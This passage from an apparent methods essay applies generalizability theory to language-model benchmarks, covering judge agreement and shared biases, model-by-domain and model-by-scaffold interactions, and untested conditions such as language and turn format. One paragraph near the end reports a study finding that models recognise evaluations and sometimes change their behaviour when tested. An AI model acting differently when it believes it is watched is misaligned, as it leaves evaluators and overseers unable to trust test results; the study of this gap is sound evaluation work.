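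The judges agreed least on the specificity ratio, although it had the most exact definition. It is the number of names, dates, amounts and similar details divided by the number of words. The models miscounted the words, sometimes reporting a tenth of the true number and sometimes more than twice as many. Replacing their counts with the correct ones raised the average correlation between judges from .23 to .47. Precise instructions therefore don't guarantee agreement if the judges can't carry them out.

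Boustanifar and Mansouri used inexpensive models and one prompt per measure. On a sample of 250 calls, newer models from OpenAI and Google agreed more than their predecessors on the specificity ratio (.61, up from .37), while agreement on how clearly managers answered rose only from .68 to .73.

Language models can be more consistent judges than people. In a set of machine-written summaries, where the object of measurement was the summarisation system, Anand found that the ratio of σ²(mj) to σ²(m) was .07 to .13 for language models, .34 for human experts and .67 for crowd workers. These ratios correspond to single-judge ceilings of .88 to .93, .75 and .60. Anand warns that this is one quality rating on one old task, which may make the models look better than they are.

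### Biases that all judges share

A preference that all judges share, such as one for long answers, becomes part of the universe score because σ²(mj) contains only what judges disagree about, as in Kishore's simulation.

Suppose that true differences in quality between models have a variance of .03, that a preference shared by all judges and unrelated to quality adds .02, and that σ²(mj) is .0125. A G study would estimate σ²(m) as .05. The single-judge ceiling would be .05 / .0625 = .80, but coverage, the squared correlation with quality, would be .03 / .0625 = .48. Adding judges could bring Eρ² to 1.00 but coverage to no more than .60. If a developer removed the shared preference, coverage with a single judge would rise to .71, but the judges would look less reliable because the ceiling would fall from .80 to .71.

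Real judges reward length, or something correlated with it. Anand found that answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the three public item sets. Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more complete. On Anand's own questions, many of which limit the length or format of an answer, length and score were uncorrelated.

In the summary data, reliability improved more than accuracy as the design grew. Moving from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability (Eρ²) from .71 to .96, but rank agreement with the human experts (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) rose only from .60 to .71. The last few increases in the size of the design didn't improve agreement at all.

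With one judge and one prompt, even the judge's individual errors can't be detected, because there is no other judge to compare it with. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers against ten-point checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was .522 for its verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and .523 for the correct verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed and couldn't show how accurate the judge was.

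A panel from one model family similarly can't reveal a bias that all its judges share. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight medical answers without knowing which model had written them. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. In a mixed panel, this preference adds to σ²(mj). If all the judges came from one family and shared the preference, it would add to σ²(m) instead and raise the ceiling. High agreement in such a panel shows that another judge from the same family would probably give a similar ranking, but not that a judge from outside the family would.

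Judges may favor models from their own family partly because the wording is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that this preference shrank by 61% after controlling for the probability the judge assigned to each text. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Self-preference explained less than 5% of σ²(mj) in Anand's data, so judges in a mixed panel disagree mostly for other reasons.

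Mixing judges from different model families reveals some shared preferences, but judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by the formula used earlier for related items. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and when they were unanimous they were right 91% of the time.

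Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that more accurate judges can share more of their errors. Ten judges based on five small open models provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Three Gemini judges were equivalent to 1.6, so using three companies instead of one did not make the judges more independent. Adding the small models to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the panel's equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three frontier judges was right slightly more often than that of the larger panel.

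In both studies, the object of measurement is a single question or pair of answers, so the counts of independent judges don't carry over directly to a leaderboard. Mistakes that judges share distort a ranking only when they favour some models over others, because raising every score equally leaves the order of the models unchanged. Finding the mistakes that favour some models requires trusted labels for answers from each model.

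## Tasks and benchmarks: whether a model's standing carries over

A model that leads on competition mathematics may be mediocre at rebooking an airline passenger. To measure how far models change places from one kind of work to another, an analyst adds a facet for the domain, which can be a kind of task or a whole benchmark. Each item belongs to one domain, and a score splits into

X = μ + m + d + md + i + mi

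The domain effect d is how easy or hard a whole domain is. The model-by-domain interaction md is how much better or worse a model does in one domain than its general level and the domain's difficulty predict. The terms i and mi now cover only differences between items in the same domain. Of the components a study can estimate, σ²(md) is the most directly relevant to breadth, because when it is large, a model's standing in one domain is a poor predictor of its standing in another.

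With n(d) domains and n(i) items in each, relative error is

σ²(δ) = σ²(md)/n(d) + σ²(mi)/[n(d)n(i)]

As with σ²(mj) and judges, more items don't reduce the first term. Only more domains do.

### Practical tests of students and service members

The worry about variation between tasks comes from education. Around 1990, several American states were trying out practical assessments in place of multiple-choice tests, and many people expected disagreement between graders to be the main weakness. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) compared five datasets in which people were the objects of measurement, including schoolchildren who worked out what was inside a sealed box by connecting a circuit to it and Marines who set up a helicopter landing zone.

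| People tested | Variance due to person-by-task interaction | Tasks needed for Eρ² of .80 (one rater) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science | 82% | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 49% | 15 |
| Pupils, Californian science assessment | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 35 |

Raters added almost no error in any of the five. The interaction also appeared among tasks that looked nearly identical. Pupils' rankings changed from one sealed box to the next, although all six boxes posed the same kind of puzzle.

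When 26 pupils did two of the science tasks in May and again in October, the person-by-task interaction accounted for 32% of the variance. Another 59% came from pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. A single session could not have separated the two, and 91% of the variance would have looked like differences between tasks. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* took up this problem after Cronbach and others had pointed out that the researchers' 1993 reading of the interaction might be wrong. A benchmark with hundreds of items largely avoids the problem because luck on single runs averages out within each domain, but a comparison that rests on one long agent task per domain still has it.

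The format of a test can matter as much as its topic. Shavelson and colleagues gave 186 pupils the same two science tasks in four formats: direct observation, a notebook record, a computer simulation and short written questions. Scores from two randomly chosen formats correlated at only .42 on average. Notebooks were a reasonable substitute for observation (.71 and .84 on the two tasks), but the simulation and the written questions were not.

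A test builder can shrink the interaction by making all the tasks slight variations of one another. Brennan calls this an example of the "reliability-validity paradox", because the coefficient rises while the universe of generalization narrows.

### Spreading tasks over more benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the model-by-domain component for AI agents. Their main data are 29,923 task attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks with tasks that include web browsing, software repair, airline customer service and reproducing the results of scientific papers. The data include 54 models (the same model at two reasoning-effort settings counts as two) and 13 scaffolds.

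On the logit scale, the variance between models was about .61 and the model-by-benchmark variance about .27. If scaffold effects were averaged out, models' universe scores on two of these benchmarks would correlate at .61 / (.61 + .27) = .69. Leaderboards often use one scaffold per model, which adds two more sources of error. Some models work better with a given scaffold on all benchmarks (variance .13), and some only on particular benchmarks (.30). The table applies the formula for relative error to the published components, with one scaffold throughout.

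| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Total tasks | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | .45 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | .46 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | .62 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | .72 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | .75 |

Spreading the original 90 tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the coefficient from .45 to .72, while using ten times as many tasks from one benchmark would hardly raise it. Running all the tasks cost more than $47,000, but Hardy, Azam and colleagues project that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a coefficient of .71 for $8,144. Even with an unlimited number of benchmarks, the coefficient would reach only .82, because the scaffold would still be the same.

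The individual components are less certain than the overall pattern. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the analysis has little information for separating how well a model suits a benchmark from how well it suits the scaffold used there. The standard deviation of the model-by-benchmark effect is .52, with an interval from .12 to .80. CORE-Bench Hard separates models unusually well, and leaving it out lowered the reliability of the whole set more than leaving out any other benchmark. A tenth benchmark that barely distinguished the models would therefore improve reliability less than the formula predicts.

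The researchers estimated each model's general level from the leaderboard and compared the resulting ranking with results on four other agent benchmarks. Where one of the four overlapped with a leaderboard benchmark, they first removed the leaderboard benchmark. The average rank agreement (Kendall's τ) was .79, compared with .46 for a plain average of the leaderboard scores. This suggests that the general level carries over to similar benchmarks. But three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, and the bootstrap intervals for the improvement over the plain average all included zero.

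A model's standing on safety may carry over between benchmarks less well than its standing on agent skills, though the evidence is thin. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the model-by-benchmark interaction made up about 59% of the random variance, and the generalizability coefficient over four benchmarks and four scaffolds was .25. The paper projects that using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to .51, but tripling the benchmarks alone would raise it by almost exactly as much. With only five models in the analysis, the interval around the .25 estimate runs from 0 to .88.

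### Random and fixed domains

All these coefficients treat domains as random. If exactly these domains matter to the user, they are fixed, and the average of a model's interactions with them is part of what the user wants to know. The term σ²(md)/n(d) then moves from the error into the universe score:

| | Domains random | Domains fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Universe-score variance | σ²(m) | σ²(m) + σ²(md)/n(d) |
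| Relative error | σ²(md)/n(d) + σ²(mi)/[n(d)n(i)] | σ²(mi)/[n(d)n(i)] |

Universe-score variance and relative error variance have the same sum whether tasks are treated as random or fixed, but the coefficient can change a great deal. In Brennan's analysis of the Californian science assessment, with five tasks and three raters, the variance between pupils is .298, the averaged pupil-by-task interaction is .099 and the remaining relative error is .010. With random tasks, the interaction counts as error, and Eρ² is .298 / .407 = .73. If the five tasks were the only ones of interest, the interaction would count as universe-score variance, and Eρ² would be .397 / .407 = .98.

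A company that will use a model only to translate manuals and answer customers' emails can reasonably treat those two domains as fixed. Someone who publishes a leaderboard as a ranking of general ability can't treat its domains as fixed, because readers also care about work it doesn't cover. As with items, though, treating the domains as random doesn't make them a random sample, and benchmark builders tend to choose work that is easy to score. How far any conclusion extends to other domains is a separate question of inference. Researchers can't estimate σ²(md) from a study of only one domain.

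### One universe score for each domain

Using a single σ²(md) assumes that every pair of domains is equally related, although mathematics is probably closer to physics than to customer service. Multivariate generalizability theory, which Cronbach and his co-authors included in their 1972 book, drops this assumption. It gives each model a separate universe score in every domain and estimates a covariance matrix, with each domain's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere.

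Suppose a benchmark has 300 mathematics items and 100 customer-service items, and the universe scores have this matrix:

| | Mathematics | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | .010 | .005 |
| Customer service | .005 | .010 |

The correlation between the domains is .005 / .010 = .50. If σ²(mi) is .12 in both, relative error is .12/300 = .0004 for mathematics and .12/100 = .0012 for customer service. The separate coefficients are then .96 for mathematics and .89 for customer service.

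Most leaderboards also publish a composite, which is a weighted average of the domain scores. With weights a and b, its two variances are

universe-score variance = a²σ²(1) + b²σ²(2) + 2abσ(12)

relative error = a²σ²(δ1) + b²σ²(δ2)

Here σ(12) is the covariance between the domains. The error has no covariance term because the domains use different items. If one judge scored both, that judge's liking for a particular model would affect both scores, and the errors would covary too.

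With equal weights, the universe-score variance is .0025 + .0025 + .0025 = .0075 and the error variance is .0001 + .0003 = .0004, so Eρ² is .0075 / .0079 = .95. The percentage correct over all 400 items would instead weight mathematics three times as heavily. The last column below shows coverage for a user whose intended quality is the equally weighted average of the two universe scores.

| Weight on mathematics | Weight on customer service | Eρ² | Coverage |
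|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .50 | .95 | .95 |
| .75 | .25 | .96 | .89 |
| 1 | 0 | .96 | .72 |

Dropping customer service would raise Eρ² slightly but reduce coverage by almost a quarter. A developer who chose the weights by the Eρ² they produce would have no reason to keep that domain. The weights have to come from a judgment about which domains matter and how much.

The simpler components can also be computed from the matrix. The average covariance between domains is σ²(m), here .005, and the average variance minus the average covariance is σ²(md), also .005. If the two domains were a random sample, Eρ² for the equally weighted composite would be .005 / .0079 = .63 instead of .95.

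σ²(md) can be large even when models keep the same ranking across benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks rank all models identically, but universe scores have a standard deviation of ten points on one and two points on the other. The average variance is .0052 and the covariance is .0020, so σ²(md) is .0032, which is larger than σ²(m). An analyst who sees only σ²(md) could mistake this difference in spread for a difference in ranking.

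### Six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The largest study of this kind, Hardy and colleagues' *AI Cartography*, analyzes submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard up to March 2025 on six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), BBH (a mix of hard reasoning tasks), MuSR (informal multi-step reasoning), the hardest level of MATH, and IFEval (following instructions).

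The variance analysis used one score per benchmark for each of 4,281 models. It described each model by its architecture (the base model family and generation), its contributor (who submitted it) and its deployment type (how it was tuned, merged or compressed), and crossed these three facets with the benchmarks. It did not include a separate effect for each model.

| Source | Share of variance | Effect on the order of models |
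|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% | None |
| Contributor | 8.6% | Same on every benchmark |
| Architecture | 4.2% | Same on every benchmark |
| Deployment | 1.9% | Same on every benchmark |
| Interactions among these three | 12.5% | Same on every benchmark |
| Their interactions with the benchmark | 14.8% | Differs between benchmarks |
| Residual | 15.0% | Mixed |

The 43.1% mostly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which cancel in a ranking. Models answered 49% of the BBH items correctly on average but only 12% of the MATH items. Two benchmarks with the same average could test unrelated skills and add nothing to the 43.1%, so the figure doesn't measure how different the tested skills are or how much of any intended quality the leaderboard leaves out.

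Among the rows that affect the order of models, the effects that stay the same across benchmarks add up to 27.2% of the variance, and the benchmark interactions and the residual add up to 29.8%. Counting the 27.2% as universe-score variance gives a coefficient of .272 / (.272 + .298) = .48 for one benchmark and .272 / (.272 + .298/6) = .85 for the average of all six. Both coefficients are probably too low, because two submissions with the same contributor, architecture and deployment type can differ consistently on every benchmark, and the analysis counts that difference as part of the residual.

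Hardy and colleagues also examined the answers to individual items. They compared six structures, including a separate ability for each benchmark and a single ability behind all of them, and preferred a bifactor model. In this model, the chance of a correct answer depends on a general factor that affects every item and a remainder specific to the item's benchmark. The general factor closely followed model size, measured by the number of parameters.

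The remainders, meaning the part of each benchmark's scores that the general factor doesn't explain, were measured much less reliably than the general factor. In tests on subsets of the items, the general factor had a reliability of .85, compared with .68 for the IFEval remainder, .62 for MATH and .25 to .29 for the other four. These subsets therefore gave little dependable information about what a model's GPQA or BBH score adds beyond general ability.

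Some pairs of items, including pairs from different benchmarks, also remained correlated under every structure. When the researchers shuffled the items among the benchmarks at random, the fit of the bifactor model worsened only modestly, so the benchmark labels explain only part of what the items share beyond general ability. A G study that treats the six benchmarks as separate domains may therefore overstate how many independent domains the leaderboard contains.

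### Size and the top of the ranking

The study's two reliability figures for the effect of model size measure how consistent the size trend is, not how reliably models are ranked. Each is the square of the average slope divided by the sum of that square and the variance of the slope. For the published benchmark scores, the figure was .53. At that value, if a tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by ten points on average, the gain would have a standard deviation of about nine points across benchmarks, contributors and other conditions, so the size trend in one setting is a poor guide to the trend in another.

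For the general factor, the slope's reliability was .97. Hardy and colleagues calculated this from variation across resampled sets of items, after controlling for contributor and deployment type, and they warn that the two figures aren't directly interchangeable. The link between size and general ability hardly depended on which items were in the sample, but this doesn't mean that larger models improve equally at everything. Size had almost no effect on most of the benchmark remainders, with MMLU-Pro the clear exception.

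Ranking the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average preserved the broad order (a Spearman correlation of .86) but rearranged the top. Only one of the roughly 43 models in the original top 1% stayed there, though about 90% remained in the top tenth. The researchers attribute the changes to noise in the leaderboard, but some may reflect real skills that the general factor excludes. For example, a model tuned to follow instructions can earn a high average through IFEval and lose that advantage in the new ranking, so a user who wants instructions followed would prefer the old ranking.

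The variance shares have several limitations. Most combinations of architecture, contributor and deployment type have few or no submissions, so the higher-order interactions are only descriptive. The contributor label combines the submitter's account with whether the model or its base model is still available, and it serves as a proxy for training data, computing budgets and documentation habits, which nobody recorded. The four main shares kept the same order under coarser and finer groupings, but their sizes are less certain. With only six benchmarks, a Bayesian version of the analysis gave a range of 25% to 79% for the benchmark share. The analysis also covers only older open models, and none of the closed frontier models that most leaderboard readers now compare.

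### Whether a general factor means breadth

Other researchers have found general factors in different collections of scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of .73 between twelve tests taken by 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the average correlation between eight benchmarks was .82, and one component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five of those benchmarks.

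Some analyses find more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, with a correlation of .51 between comprehension and reasoning. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reduced 44 benchmarks to a small number of skills and found differences between models that their average scores hid. *One Capability or Many?* notes that the number of factors depends as much on the analyst's rule for keeping a factor as on the data.

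The strength of a general factor, like Eρ², depends on which models are in the sample. The earlier formula gives the correlation between two domains as σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(md)]. The correlation is .83 in a mixed group of small and large models with σ²(m) at .010 and σ²(md) at .002. It falls to .33 among models of similar strength, with σ²(m) at .001 and the same σ²(md). So even when the correlation is .8 across hundreds of models of all sizes, the top ten can often rank differently from one domain to another.

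*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* contains a possible case of this. HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro correlated at only .04, while nearly all the other pairs correlated strongly. But the study had data on as few as five models for some pairs, so the low correlation could also be due to chance.

A high correlation between benchmarks has two possible explanations. They may test much the same skill under different names, which is how *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its single factor. Or they may test different skills that both improve in larger models with more training, just as height and vocabulary both increase with age among schoolchildren. Factor analysis starts from the correlations, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

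A change that affects one benchmark but not another can help show that they measure different skills. In Hardy and colleagues' data, models with a chat template, a format associated with instruction tuning, did much better on the IFEval remainder (by 1.82 on the latent scale) and worse on the MuSR remainder (by 1.03). The general factor hardly differed (−0.22). The comparison is observational, so other differences between the models may be responsible, but the pattern is hard to explain if the two benchmarks measure only one shared skill.

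Another approach is to add tests that theory predicts are unrelated. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends checking that a reasoning score correlates with related abilities, such as working memory, and not with distinct ones, such as social intelligence. If a reasoning benchmark correlated as strongly with a social-intelligence benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark, its scores would give little evidence of reasoning in particular. Most published factor analyses can't make this comparison well because they use whatever benchmarks already have results for enough models. For example, all six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard consist of written questions with automatic scoring. A general factor among them is good evidence that a model's standing carries over to more tests of that kind, but much weaker evidence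 of how the model would handle a long task with tools or an impatient customer.

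## Conditions that were never varied

The six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard are also all in English. Language is therefore a hidden facet of the leaderboard, meaning a condition that could have varied but was held constant. *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) explains how such a facet distorts a coefficient, usually by making it too high. Brennan calls this "the problem of one".

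### How an interaction turns into signal

Suppose an investigator tests models on n(i) mathematics items and wants to know how the models would rank in any domain. All the models answer the same items, so difficulty cancels and their average scores differ only because of m, md and the average of mi over the items.

The term md is a model's particular strength or weakness in mathematics. Since every item is a mathematics item, md has the same value in all of a model's scores, just as m does. No analysis of these scores can separate the two, so the estimate of universe-score variance contains both:

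reported Eρ² = [σ²(m) + σ²(md)] / [σ²(m) + σ²(md) + σ²(mi)/n(i)]

But the investigator wanted the ranking to hold in other domains, where this model's strength in mathematics would be no help. For that purpose md is error:

intended Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(md) + σ²(mi)/n(i)]

The denominators are identical because the scores are the same. Only σ²(md) has moved, from the signal to the error. In Michael Kane's vocabulary, the first coefficient is for a restricted universe and the second for the target universe. Dividing one by the other shows how far apart they are:

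intended Eρ² = reported Eρ² × σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(md)]

The last factor is the correlation between models' universe scores in two different domains.

In the following example, all the numbers are invented. Let σ²(m) be .010, σ²(md) .006 and σ²(mi) .20, with 1,000 items in total.

| Design | Ranking is meant to hold for | Signal | Relative error | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | That domain | .016 | .0002 | .988 |
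| One domain | All domains | .010 | .0062 | .617 |
| Six domains | All domains | .010 | .0012 | .893 |

A study of one domain yields the .988 in the first row, even if its readers want to generalize to all domains, for which the coefficient is the .617 in the second row. The models' scores on two 1,000-item mathematics tests would correlate at about .988, but the correlation would fall to about .617 if the second test came from another domain. Spreading 1,000 items over six domains divides σ²(md) by six and raises the coefficient for all domains from .617 to .893.

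The dependability index is inflated more, because the study also cannot estimate the hidden facet's main effect. If this domain is unusually easy, every model's score is too high by the same amount, and the error cannot be detected from the data. With σ²(d) at .020 and σ²(i) at .06, Φ would be .98 in the one-domain study but .28 for all domains.

### Why more data doesn't help

Brennan calls this bias structural to distinguish it from statistical bias, which is a fault in the estimation method. ANOVA estimates the one-domain coefficient correctly, but the investigator wanted a different coefficient. Testing more models narrows the interval around .988, which makes the wrong figure look more trustworthy. Using 10,000 items instead of 1,000 raises the reported coefficient to .999 but the intended one only to .624.

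Repeating the study doesn't help either, even in a new domain each time. If twenty laboratories each tested models in a different single domain, each would find a coefficient near .988, and so would their average, because every coefficient includes σ²(md) as signal.

According to Brennan, testing organisations make this mistake when they defend their essay scoring. They give two raters the answers to one essay question, find a high correlation, repeat this for many other questions and conclude that the scores are reliable. With the variance components from the earlier essay example (.25 for students, .15 for student-by-question, .04 for student-by-rater and .12 for the rest), two raters marking the same question would agree at

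(.25 + .15) / (.25 + .15 + .04 + .12) = .71

For a student's standing on any question, the coefficient for one question and one rater is .25 / .56 = .45. Averaging the correlations from a hundred questions would still give about .71.

If the same models took part in all twenty studies, an analyst could combine their scores into one table with domain as a facet and estimate σ²(md) from it. Averaging the coefficients doesn't allow this estimate because it discards how each model's score in one domain relates to its score in another.

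### A smaller study that varies the facet

Brennan proposes an auxiliary G study that measures the same objects under at least two conditions of the hidden facet. This study can be smaller than the main one and still approximately separate the two components. He cites Gao, Brennan and Guo (2015), *Modeling Measurement Facets and Assessing Generalizability in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, on using several G studies together when no single dataset covers every facet.

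In the invented example, the auxiliary study only has to estimate the factor σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(md)]. A laboratory could give some of its models a second test from another domain and correlate the two sets of scores. With 15 models and an observed correlation of .62, the 95% interval would run from about .15 to .86. With 60 models it would run from .43 to .75. Even the smaller study would show that .988 doesn't apply to other domains, but it would be too small to establish the right value. The models in the auxiliary study need to be as varied as those in the main study, because σ²(m) depends on the mix of models. Two domains also give a poor idea of how much domains differ in general, so adding a third or fourth may help more than adding items.

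Without an auxiliary study, an analyst can sometimes still report a range for the coefficient. Brennan considers a test that always has one narrative and one persuasive essay question. The two types are fixed, since every version of the test includes both, but the questions are random. With only one question of each type, nobody can tell whether a student is good at persuasive writing or just did well on this question. The analyst has to treat type and question together as random, which makes the coefficient too low, or together as fixed, which makes it too high.

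| Treatment (two raters for each answer) | Signal | Relative error | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and questions both random | .25 | .12 | .68 |
| Types fixed, questions random (intended) | .29 | .08 | .78 |
| Types and questions both fixed | .34 | .03 | .92 |

Only the first and last rows can come from the test's own data. Brennan recommends reporting both as the ends of a range. Leaderboards with one benchmark per skill have the same problem. If GPQA is the only science benchmark, a high score may reflect skill in science or a good fit with GPQA's question style.

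### One scoring engine

Brennan applies the argument to automated scoring engines, programs that grade essays. In his invented example, one engine marks both of a student's essays, and its tendency to score particular students higher or lower has a variance of .05. (In a benchmark, this is the interaction that sets the single-judge ceiling.) The universe-score variance is .29 and the other relative error is .08. A school that might switch to another engine needs the coefficient .29 / .42 = .69. Brennan's components imply that a study with only this engine would include the .05 in the signal, giving .34 / .42 = .81.

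If the engine's owner cares only about that engine, .81 is the right figure. Estimating the .69 requires a study with at least two engines. Using a different rater for each essay, instead of one engine for both, would raise the coefficient slightly, from .690 to .725, because the two raters' biases for or against a student would partly offset each other, while a single engine's bias would affect both scores.

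A second hidden facet is the set of graded essays used to train the engine. Another set from the same population might have produced an engine that scores differently. Brennan therefore objects to the usual way of validating an engine by comparing its scores with human raters' scores. Analysts treat the raters as a random sample but the engine as fixed, so only the human scores appear to contain error. He suggests training the engine on several sets of essays and including the set as a facet. For a language model used as a judge, the closest equivalent that an evaluator can vary is probably the model version.

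### What model evaluations usually hold fixed

**Language.** In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. The model-by-language interaction made up 6.9% of the variance on knowledge tests and 9.4% on reasoning tests, or about five percentage points of accuracy in both cases. An interaction of a given size lowers a coefficient more when the models differ less overall, and differences between models made up 66.7% of the variance on the knowledge tests but only 12.7% on the reasoning tests. If the scores are averages over many benchmarks, the correction factor for language is 66.7 / (66.7 + 6.9) = .91 for knowledge and 12.7 / (12.7 + 9.4) = .57 for reasoning. An English-only reasoning score could be a poor guide to how models rank across all languages.

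Both factors are probably too high, because Uppadhyay and colleagues had already removed the part of the interaction they could explain, for example by how many pieces each model splits a language's words into. The estimates are also rough, because they come from only seven models.

The top of a ranking can change between languages even when the rest is fairly stable. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), rankings in single languages correlated strongly with the overall ranking, but the best model overall, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came first in only 55 of 91 languages. It was significantly behind the winner in only eight of the other 36, so many of the changes at the top may be due to chance.

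Models' political opinions seem to depend much more on language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 40% to 50% of pairs of models swapped order when the test was in a language other than English. If the rankings were unrelated, about half of all pairs would swap. Some of the reported swaps are between models with nearly equal scores, though, and may not reappear in another run.

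**Single-turn format.** Many benchmarks test one reply to one request, while users often hold longer conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) compared models' safety scores in both settings and found a rank correlation of .73. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth place on single requests to first in conversations, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The two parts of the benchmark cover different kinds of risk, so the length of the exchange may not be the only reason the rankings differ. *TurnWise* (2026) isolates the effect of the conversation format better by comparing a model's reply in a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single request.

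The answer format can also matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, switching the same items from multiple choice to open-ended answers raised measured safety on some benchmarks and lowered it on another, by about 5 to 20 percentage points. But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from that of scoring method, just as Brennan's test can't separate question from type.

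**Tool access and scaffolds.** An agent's scaffold determines which tools it can use and how. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for three models under two scaffolds. When the scaffold changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 at medium effort fell from 46% to 12%. Both dropped 34 points, so the gap between them did not change. The third model, o4-mini, dropped nearly 48 points, so how it compares with the other two depends on the scaffold.

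Hidden scaffolds distort comparisons between models more when each model has its own scaffold. The scaffold's general quality then no longer cancels, and the apparent signal becomes σ²(m) + σ²(s) + σ²(ms), where s is the scaffold. In their study of AI agents, Hardy and colleagues calculated both coefficients for nine benchmarks. The coefficients ranged from .935 to .994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but from .148 to .841 for ranking the models themselves. The lowest was for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, where an unlimited number of tasks would raise the coefficient only from .148 to .153. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but that alone cannot explain the gap between the two ranges.

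On SWE-bench Verified, scaffolds appear to account for 38% of the variance in results. However, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) points out that most runs are the only evidence about both their model and their scaffold, so the data hardly determine how much each contributes. It recommends running every new model in one reference scaffold, and a few strong models in every new scaffold. With the first step, no model benefits from a generally better scaffold, but the scaffold remains a hidden facet because the reference scaffold may suit some models better than others. The second step can show how much that matters if several models are run in several scaffolds.

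A crossed study of this kind can be very small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, changing a single setting between runs. Scores for the same model varied by up to 27 percentage points. One scaffold was the worst for all three models, which wouldn't affect a ranking, but another tripled the gap between two Claude models. Each task was attempted only once per run, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks. The study therefore suggests that the interaction between model and scaffold deserves attention, but measures it imprecisely.

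**Time.** Evaluators usually test each model in one short period. For example, all the models in *Safety Under Scaffolding* were versions from February 2026. A provider can later change a model without renaming it, and the websites an agent uses can change too. Repeated runs on the same afternoon don't capture these changes. The occasion mattered a great deal in the earlier study of pupils tested in May and again in October. To measure its effect for models, an evaluator would have to test the same model names on the same items again weeks or months later.

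**Being tested.** Models often recognise an evaluation and guess its purpose, and they occasionally change their behaviour in response, according to *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, an OpenAI report by Hsu and Arnesen (2026). A benchmark can't vary this facet by adding items, because every item is part of a test. Hsu and Arnesen instead compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with the same models' decisions in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, but the gap was larger for some models than for others. Evaluation scores therefore understate how well these models behave in real use, and the differences in the gap can also change their ranking.

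### Checking a published coefficient

A reader can check any published coefficient by listing the conditions of the evaluation and marking those that had only one value. For each of these, the direction of the bias depends on what the reader wants to know:

- If the ranking should hold under other conditions too, the coefficient is too high.
- If only the tested condition matters, the coefficient needs no correction for that facet.
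- If the analysis treated conditions as a random sample but the reader cares about exactly those conditions, the coefficient is too low.

The table applies this to the coefficient of .85 calculated earlier for the average of the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks. That calculation treated the benchmarks as random.

| Facet | Condition in the data | Bias in the .85 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Too high for use in other languages |
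| Turns | One request, one answer | Too high for conversations |
| Tools | None | Too high for work as an agent |
| Being tested | Always | Too high for real use, if models react to tests differently |
| Benchmark for each skill | One | Too low if only these six skills matter |

A hidden facet inflates a coefficient because it pushes all of a model's scores in the same direction. Run-to-run noise varies from item to item, so it counts as error and doesn't inflate the signal. Running each item only once therefore doesn't belong on the list.

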